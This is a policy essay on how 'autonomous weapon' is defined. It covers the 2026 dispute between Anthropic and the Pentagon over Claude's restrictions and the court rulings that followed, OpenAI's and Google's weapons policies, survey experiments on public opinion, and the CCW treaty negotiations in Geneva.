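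Opponents of regulation can also confuse the broad and narrow senses of the term, by treating the long record of older autonomous weapons as if it applied to AI-directed swarms. Yudilevich, writing on a *Times of Israel* blog, quotes Michael Horowitz, a professor and former Pentagon official, as saying in March 2026 that the US military had used autonomous weapon systems "for more than 40 years". This is true in the broad sense, but the weapons with that record use older technology. Yudilevich does not claim that AI-directed swarms share the record, and takes seriously the question of what rules should govern an army of AI drones.

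### What Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this prohibition and could not see directly how the military used the model.

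In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. By February the department was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

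In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate "selecting and engaging targets". He called "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy. He thought fully autonomous weapons might also prove critical for national defence, so he did not want a permanent ban on them. But he objected that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the oversight they would need did not exist. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

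The second half of Amodei's definition is almost the same as the Pentagon's, which is also based on selecting and engaging targets. The first half makes his definition narrower, but how much narrower depends on what "in the loop" means. Suppose an officer watches a ship's gun and can stop it at any moment. The gun is still an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, but it is probably not fully autonomous under Amodei's definition, because the officer is still involved.

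Amodei's reason for refusing concerns intelligence more than autonomy. He was describing the failings of large AI models, and a navy does not need one to shoot down a missile. His narrow use of the term is therefore reasonable for a supplier like Anthropic, which was deciding what its own product should do, but it would be a poor guide to which weapons a treaty should cover.

### Agreement in words

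On the day Amodei published his statement, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military wanted what Anthropic was refusing, writing that it had no wish to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. Amodei used nearly the same words in an interview about the dispute, reproduced in Versolexis' *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, where he described his concern as weapons that "fire without any human involvement".

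Taken literally, "without human involvement" describes almost no weapons, because somebody has to launch them. The Pentagon could send out a munition to hunt for tanks for two hours without breaking its spokesman's promise if launching counts as involvement. But if only choosing the target counts, the same munition operates without human involvement, and Anthropic's restriction would forbid Claude from controlling it. The two men could therefore both use the phrase and disagree about whether it covers this munition.

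A clearer definition might not have ended the dispute. A Pentagon official told Semafor that it had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used" and that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception". On this view, the problem was a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. That is a serious objection, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, but he held that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

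### The question about incoming missiles

The negotiators had the same difficulty with defensive weapons as the diplomats in Geneva. In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them.

The Pentagon and Anthropic give different accounts of Amodei's answer. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said Amodei told the Pentagon that it should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. Michael later said much the same in a court declaration. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have let its models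 support missile defence.

The question was fair whichever account is right, because a system that intercepts missiles by itself is selecting and engaging targets. A ban on weapons that do this needs either an exception for missile defence or a narrower definition. Anthropic offered the exception, but Michael rejected the idea behind it. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes an email from the court record in which he wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

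He was right that many weapons can be used for both defence and attack. A munition that destroys an air-defence radar protects pilots and also helps them bomb the country. But the Pentagon's own directive makes a workable distinction between the two when it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior approval. A contract could have used that exemption's wording, which describes what the weapon protects and what it fires at without labelling the whole weapon "defensive".

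### From an ultimatum to the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

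Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract in an email that said, "I think we are very close here."

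Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. It also relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down once the military had deployed it. The court accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but held that it could not impose these penalties.

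On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic under a 2018 law that the majority read as covering manipulation by "any person". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and subversion, and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

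On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending then, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in place.

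The two rulings may affect which definition of "autonomous weapon" companies use, although neither depended on the definition. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, a supplier that wants a stricter definition than the Pentagon's has a strong commercial reason not to say so.

### OpenAI's red line and its contract

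OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of the deadline. Earlier that day its chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that OpenAI and most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines.

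The contract is weaker than the red line because it adds a condition. It lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct" autonomous weapons where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

The condition matters because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to choose each target. Suppose senior officials approve a munition that searches for tanks, and the department wants an OpenAI model to direct it. Law and policy do not require a person to pick each tank, so the clause may not apply, but the red line would forbid this use.

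As further safeguards, OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. It also runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearance monitor the work. The company argues that the contract could not lead to a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board.

This argument is strong for the case of a drone that has lost its radio link and can no longer reach the cloud, but weaker for a swarm that stays connected. A model on a distant server could choose targets and send their positions to a thousand drones, each of which needs only simple software to fly there and explode. OpenAI's safety software might detect and block such a use, but the protection would then come from the monitoring rather than from where the model runs.

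OpenAI also says the contract refers to the law and policy "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong, based on the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. The wording gives some support to both sides. It cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing, and the phrase about human control has no date. The disagreement gained practical importance in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

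### Google and the companies that set no limit

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The promise applied whether or not a weapon was autonomous. Google removed it from its published principles in February 2025.

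A year later, during the dispute over Claude, more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, which The Intercept sued to obtain, of Pentagon contracts with Google and other companies. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed by late February to let the military use its Grok model in classified settings, a Pentagon official told Semafor.

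These policies restrict only what customers do with a company's own models, so they don't apply to a ship's gun that runs on older software. The comparison below therefore assumes that an engineer wants to use the company's AI to control the weapon or recommend the target.

| Policy | Would it forbid a supervised gun that shoots down missiles? | Would it forbid a loitering munition that picks its own targets? | Would it forbid recommending targets to an officer? | Whose definition counts? |
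|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction | No, it offered to allow missile defence | Yes | No | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI's stated red line | Yes, if the Pentagon's definition applies | Yes | No | Not stated |
| OpenAI's contract | Probably not | Only where law or policy requires human control | No, if the officer really decides | The Pentagon's |
| Google's promise, 2018 to 2025 | Probably not | Yes if it attacks people; unclear if it attacks radars | Probably | Google's, based on injury |
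| "All lawful uses" | No | Not if the use is lawful | Not if the use is lawful | The law's and the Pentagon's |

Google's old promise is the only one that would probably have stopped a company from supplying software like Lavender, the Israeli program that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Choosing whom to bomb directly facilitates injury, whoever gives the final approval. The later policies focus on autonomy, so they don't prohibit this software as long as an officer approves the targets. The way the term is used in debates on AI risk may have contributed to this, because a company that thinks of the danger as a swarm nobody controls can sincerely promise never to build one and still sell a program that proposes hundreds of targets a day.

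Anthropic's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" could cover more than "autonomous weapons", because warfare includes more than the weapon. An AI that planned a campaign and ordered strikes through a network might count, even if each missile only flew to the coordinates it received. But the same campaign could probably fall outside the restriction if an officer approved a long list of strikes in a few minutes.

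### What experiments found about public opinion

Surveys have generally found that more people oppose autonomous weapons than support them. Campaigners cite this opposition partly because the Martens clause, a legal provision that first appeared in an 1899 treaty, refers to "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

Horowitz doubted that people's views were so settled. In 2016 he published two survey experiments with Americans in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*. Earlier polls had asked about autonomous weapons without any context, so he varied the situation. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more supportive of using them when this would protect American troops.

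Two years later Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the common complaint that campaigners against "killer robots" were exploiting fears from films. Their article, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, reports that people who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among heavy consumers of science fiction and when the researchers mentioned popular culture before asking about the weapons.

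The second result is better evidence that films influence opinion, because the researchers controlled who read the reminder. The first may instead reflect that people who already distrust armed machines enjoy films in which the machines turn on their makers. Neither result means that the opposition is irrational, since someone can learn about a real danger from a film.

Both studies predate the AI models at the centre of the 2026 dispute, so they are better evidence of how people form opinions on this subject than of what people now think. A more recent experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), had results similar to Horowitz's. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed a large sample of Americans to find out which of three concerns mattered most: accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, or the indignity of being killed by a machine. Attitudes depended significantly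 on whether respondents believed autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

These experiments measured support, which is only indirect evidence of what people think the term means. A respondent who opposes "autonomous weapons" may be picturing a robot from a film, and might have no objection to a gun that protects a ship. A direct test would give half of a random sample only the term and the other half a description that included the gun, a mine and a swarm. It would then ask both groups which weapons they would forbid. If the answers differed sharply, a poll that used only the term would be a poor measure of support for a treaty with a broad definition.

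### A defence of the narrower usage

People who write about AI risk can reply that public language does not have to follow treaty language. In English law, "assault" can mean making someone fear violence without touching them, but a newspaper is not wrong to use the word for a beating. "Autonomous weapon" does not even have a binding definition, and until September 2026 the governments in Geneva had not agreed on any definition. Amodei also defined the term in his statement, so a careful reader could tell which weapons he meant.

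Vivid examples may also win support for rules. Many people have watched the small drones in *Slaughterbots*, while few will write to their representatives about a technical issue like target profiles. If the film makes voters care about machines that choose whom to kill, the resulting rules might also protect people from simpler weapons. Young and Carpenter found a link between frightening films and opposition to autonomous weapons, which is consistent with this possibility.

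Horowitz's results are less encouraging, because news of a foreign autonomous weapon made Americans more willing to develop their own. The swarm in these warnings often belongs to an enemy, so a frightening picture of it could lead voters to demand a bigger one. Amodei himself argues something similar when he says democracies may need such weapons. The picture helps campaigners more if the drones belong to terrorists or to the viewer's own government, although Horowitz found that fear of armed groups also increased support for development.

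The finding about errors raises a problem for Anthropic's main argument. If people object to autonomous weapons because the machines make mistakes, their opposition should fade as AI becomes more reliable. Anthropic's refusal would weaken too, since it rests largely on the same ground. But the danger that a few people could use an obedient drone army to hold power grows as the drones become more reliable, and a public that had learned to worry about malfunctions would be poorly prepared for it.

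The narrow usage is therefore defensible when speakers say which weapons they mean and keep to that meaning. It misleads when a claim about swarms is taken as a claim about all autonomous weapons. For example, Amodei's remark that fully autonomous weapons are "not here today" is reasonable as a claim about armies of AI-directed drones, but a reader who knew only the broad definition would think he was denying that Harpy exists. Writers can easily avoid this confusion by calling the swarm "an AI-directed drone swarm", a term that is just as frightening and clearly excludes ships' guns.

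## Whether the weapons need a new treaty

Anthropic could restrict only the military's use of Anthropic's own product, whereas a treaty could restrict autonomous weapons regardless of who built them. By October 2026, 130 countries had signalled support for a treaty, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Russia and the United States are among the opponents. They argue that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy may reduce harm to civilians. In November 2026, the parties to the CCW gave an expert group until 2028 to write "an instrument" but did not agree on whether it should be binding.

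### Banning some weapons and limiting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use all the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Switzerland's delegate described it in September 2026 as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

Supporters of a new treaty disagree about which weapons to ban. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully. An autonomous drone that targets people under an officer's supervision could remain lawful under his wording, but not under the ICRC's.

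Under the ICRC's version, a ship's gun and a munition that searches for tanks would stay legal within limits, but a quadcopter that looks for human body heat would be illegal.

This works only with a broad definition. If "autonomous weapon" meant a machine that nobody can stop, neither the limits nor the ban would cover the munition that searches for tanks, as long as it had an abort signal.

The ban on targeting people is the most contested part. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, and artillery crews often do so without seeing them, so an opponent can ask why a drone that recognises a soldier is worse than a shell that kills everyone in a trench. The gun crew chose that trench at that moment, whereas the drone might find a medic, a farmer or a surrendering soldier, and its sensors cannot reliably tell them from lawful targets. This argument would no longer hold if sensors improved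 enough, but the ICRC also has an ethical objection to letting a machine's sensors determine who dies, which would remain however good the sensors became.

Under the ban, the ICRC would still allow a munition that recognises tanks, even though it also kills their crews, because its target profile describes a vehicle. The ban treats vehicles and people differently because a tank is almost always a military objective, whereas most people are civilians.

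### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its form. The 2025 paper *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but denies that this duty can justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

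The argument holds against a blanket ban, because a torpedo mine that attacks only submarines can respect the principle of distinction very well. But it does not apply to the ICRC's two-tier approach, which would not ban such a mine.

Austria argues that without new law, states will develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". For example, existing law requires a commander to take all feasible precautions, but does not specify how long a munition may search for a target. One army might allow two hours and another two weeks, and both could sincerely believe they were obeying the law. A treaty could set a limit, or at least require every army to set one and explain it.

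Opponents can reply that a fixed number of hours would suit some places badly, since two hours may be too long over a town and needlessly short over an empty sea. Detailed rules also go out of date faster than general ones as technology changes. These objections are a good reason to make limits depend on the surroundings, as the Geneva drafts do with the phrase "context-appropriate".

The fact that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons doesn't settle whether they need a new treaty. The general rules on attacks also applied to mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but states still wrote CCW protocols on all three, evidently because they thought specific rules would be clearer or stricter. Those precedents don't prove that autonomous weapons need a protocol too.

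### Who answers for a mistake

Supporters of a treaty often argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. If a munition sent to hunt for tanks destroys an ambulance, the commander did not intend to hit it, and the programmer may not have known where the munition would be used. The law of war crimes mostly punishes people who intended a wrong or knowingly risked it. It also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

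The reply is that somebody will usually be at fault. If the commander knew that ambulances were using the road, launching the munition may itself have been a crime. If the manufacturer hid a defect, a court can hold it liable. If everyone took reasonable care, the strike was an accident, and shells and guided bombs also cause accidents for which nobody goes to prison. The state may still owe compensation if its forces broke the law.

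This reply deals with the idea that nobody could ever be responsible, but it does less to answer the worry that such accidents will become more common. The harder a weapon is to predict, the more often its users can honestly say they did not expect what it did. A ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate would help, because the launch itself would be the violation, whatever the weapon hit. The argument is therefore a good one for a rule on predictability, but it gives little support to a ban on a reliable munition that attacks only radars.

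The definition also affects who can be held responsible for a mistaken strike. If a program proposes a target and an officer approves it after 20 seconds, most definitions exclude the system, and a court could prosecute the officer. But the officer may have had almost no chance to notice the error. If a rule only required a responsible person, an army could comply by appointing someone without giving them enough time to check the targets.

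### Whether machines would kill fewer civilians

Russia said in September that these weapons have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and it can recognise some objects faster than a tired soldier can. If it is also more accurate, a treaty that restricted it could lead to more civilian deaths.

A lower error rate is not enough for the argument to hold, because total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes with older weapons and kills 10 civilians. Autonomous weapons halve civilian deaths per strike, but they are cheap and need no pilots, so the army makes 300 strikes and kills 300 × 0.05 = 15 civilians. If greater accuracy instead let the army destroy the same targets with 50 strikes, it would kill two or three.

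No published data show which of these is more likely. The success of guidance software on Ukrainian drones does not settle the question, because pilots had already marked the targets.

Even a strong precision argument would leave most of the two-tier approach intact. An accurate munition that attacks tanks would remain lawful, and limits on its search area would hinder it little if it usually finds its target quickly. The two conflict over weapons that target people. If an army could show that a drone killed fewer bystanders than mortars did when both attacked infantry, a ban would put more bystanders at risk, and its supporters would have to rely on their ethical objection. A government that believes it has such a weapon could support its case by publishing error rates from realistic trials.

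### What the September 2026 report requires

According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the conference's preparatory committee that the agreed elements affirm humanitarian law and its related prohibitions. They require control and human judgement so that use of the weapons complies with the law. They also include measures on reducing risk throughout a weapon's life and on responsibility for its use.

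One way to see how much of this is new is to ask whether an army that already obeys the law would have to change anything. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS set out the rules in detail, and its choice of verbs is revealing:

| Rule in the December 2025 draft | Wording | Is it already law? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering | "prohibited" | Yes |
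| Do not attack civilians with LAWS | "prohibited" | Yes |
| Do not use LAWS if you cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires | "prohibited" | Largely |
| Do not make, acquire or transfer LAWS that nobody can use lawfully | "shall refrain" | Only in part |
| Keep context-appropriate human judgement and control | "is needed" | Disputed |
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of strikes | "should" | Not as separate limits |
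| Make sure that LAWS can be deactivated in time, or that they destroy or disable themselves | "should" | Not as a general rule |
| Review whether new weapons are lawful | "should" | Yes, for parties to Additional Protocol I |
| Reduce bias in data and excessive trust in machines | "should" | No |

The firmest wording mostly restates existing duties, and most of the new content is advice. The main exception was a paragraph on making and transferring weapons, which stated a partly new duty in firm wording, but In den Bosch removed it the day before the adoption. Armenia also regretted that the revised text did not address the risk that transfers could put weapons in the wrong hands.

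One smaller change shows how the compromise worked. The December text would have required states to ensure that the people using LAWS understood the weapons' abilities and limits. In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would require states to ensure only that it was possible. A state could meet that standard by giving its operators a clear manual, even if they never read it.

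The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. Turkey's statement before the adoption lists the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must". But Turkey reads "must" as covering only the duties a state already has, so the stronger verb does not give Turkey a new duty.

Turkey also told the meeting that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. In its view, a weapon may navigate and protect itself autonomously within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Other states may read the phrase more strictly, and because the report is not a treaty, no court is likely to decide which reading is correct.

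The December draft would also have restricted LAWS to "military objects". The ICRC wants a tighter limit, such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature. A weapon could then attack a tank but not a civilian lorry that soldiers had taken over. In den Bosch did not mention a limit on targets when he summarised the adopted elements. Armies that expect an enemy to move troops in ordinary lorries have an obvious reason to resist one.

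Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes that the talks' report does not fully reflect the progress made but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. That seems fair. A state that already follows the law strictly would need to do little to comply with the report, but negotiators could turn several of its recommendations into duties by changing "should" to "shall".

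### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists cite several different totals, and each one counts support for something different:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the rolling text |
| September 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the elements |
| October 2026 | 130 | A new treaty, in any forum |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |
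| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument, at the midpoint of the conference |

Brazil delivered the joint statement for the group of 42, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted it as a working paper to that year's meeting of the parties. The count of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

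The 163 votes came in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a political declaration, so a state could vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty. The campaign's lower count is therefore the better measure of support for binding rules at the conference.

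### The proposals for November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with rival plans for what the experts should do next:

| Proposal | Task | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft that year |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 |
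| United States | Discuss voluntary guidelines | Five more years |
| France | Write a document with binding and non-binding parts | Not reported |
| Germany | Work on an "international instrument" instead of a protocol | Not reported |
| The conference's decision | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Report in 2028 |

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter about the talks and favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. About a dozen states wanted it done in one year. The ICRC had also asked for binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo supported that request, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

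Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations got around this by meeting informally. They had done the same in November 2024, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how a "framework protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen still required the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase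 about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The negotiators announced a deal an hour later.

Russia was the most visible opponent of binding rules, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them, as Stanciuc notes. A Brazilian diplomat said the pro-treaty states softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

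### What the new mandate allows

The experts are due to meet in March and August 2027 and report in 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down and notes that it left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

The word "elaborate" may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. The group's mandate in 2021 was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the GGE on LAWS (2022). In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and they have now asked for the instrument itself. This is progress, although it took five years and the parties have yet to settle what the instrument will be.

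The CCW's parties have turned an equally vague mandate into law before. In December 2002 they told experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, and less than a year later the parties adopted it as Protocol V. An open mandate can therefore produce a treaty if nobody blocks it at the end, but the precedent does not make one likely here. The United States and Russia have both said they prefer voluntary guidelines, and either can refuse to make the text binding in 2028.

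States tightened the CCW's rules on mines in 1996 and adopted Protocol V in November 2003. A reader's comment under Løvold's report therefore exaggerates the convention's paralysis when it claims that the CCW has achieved nothing of substance since 1995, the year of the blinding-laser protocol. Still, the convention has gone 23 years without a new protocol, which is long enough to support its critics' case.

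### Ways around the veto

The convention offers one procedure that doesn't start with consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties, 65 of the 128, can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, which could be enough. But states must adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single objection at the conference could still block it.

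The General Assembly avoids this problem because it decides by vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, at a UN conference. Days later the treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The treaty binds only states that join it. Russia never signed, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China abstained in the vote but joined in 2020, so a major power may still join a treaty it did not support at adoption.

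The UN General Assembly has already begun to discuss autonomous weapons outside the CCW. It requested consultations in New York in resolution 79/62, and In den Bosch briefed the participants. Russia opposes moving the subject out of the CCW, which it calls the best possible forum.

Willing states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could write a stronger text than Russia or the United States would accept. They would not have to use paragraph 25, and could drop "lethal" from the definition or extend the rules to policing.

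The drawback is that the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with both of those treaties. Supporters reply that a ban can influence states that never join it, by making a weapon harder to buy and more embarrassing to use. This is more plausible for a weapon that armies can do without. If autonomous drones prove decisive in a war, embarrassment will do little to restrain the countries that make them.

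### Trump and Xi on human control

While the CCW's parties argued over a mandate, the leaders of the two largest military powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

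Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

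Bessent's description is broader than the Geneva characterization in one respect, because "military decisions made with AI" would include a program that recommends targets to an officer. It could be narrower in another, because a munition can choose its own targets without using AI. The word "involved" is as vague here as it was in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The statements still make it harder for either government to argue in Geneva that human control is a fringe concern, and a promise between two rivals may influence their armies more than a treaty that neither joins. But neither government has described a rule that an outsider could check. The United States also voted against the First Committee's resolution less than a month before it proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, so its support for human involvement does not extend to binding rules.

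### How the definition changes what a treaty binds

A hypothetical state owns 50 guns to protect its ships, 5,000 munitions that search for vehicles, and 100,000 drones that can only follow a vehicle a pilot has marked. Of the 5,000 munitions, 3,000 use a fixed program and 2,000 use a neural network.

A treaty that used the Red Cross definition would cover the guns and the munitions, 5,050 weapons in all. The September 2026 characterization would probably cover the same weapons. If the treaty defined autonomous weapons as those that use AI to select targets, it would cover only the 2,000 munitions with neural networks, assuming the guns run on older software. If a weapon had to have all five of China's characteristics, the treaty would cover none of the state's weapons.

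A software update could give the drones a search mode, and a treaty based on capability would then cover up to 105,050 weapons. The state might have to review the drones again and train its pilots in the new limits, even if it planned to keep the mode switched off. Armies would therefore have a reason to keep search modes out of drones that do not need them, which supporters of a treaty would welcome, but an army that wants the option would have a reason to oppose a definition based on capability.

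The definition also affects which states join. If a broad treaty attracted only states that together own a fifth of the world's autonomous weapons, it would apply to only a fifth of those weapons. A treaty limited to weapons with all five of China's characteristics might attract every state but apply to almost no weapons. A broad definition with lenient rules for ships' guns and air defences could apply to more weapons than either, because a state might accept that its weapons are autonomous if it can keep most of them.

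According to EJIL: Talk!, the questions that paragraph 25 left unresolved are likely to return in any future negotiations. Russia and the United States have at least accepted the paragraph's wording once, but in a non-binding report. If the next text is binding, they will have more reason to ask for exceptions, and subparagraph (c) already allows states to add them.
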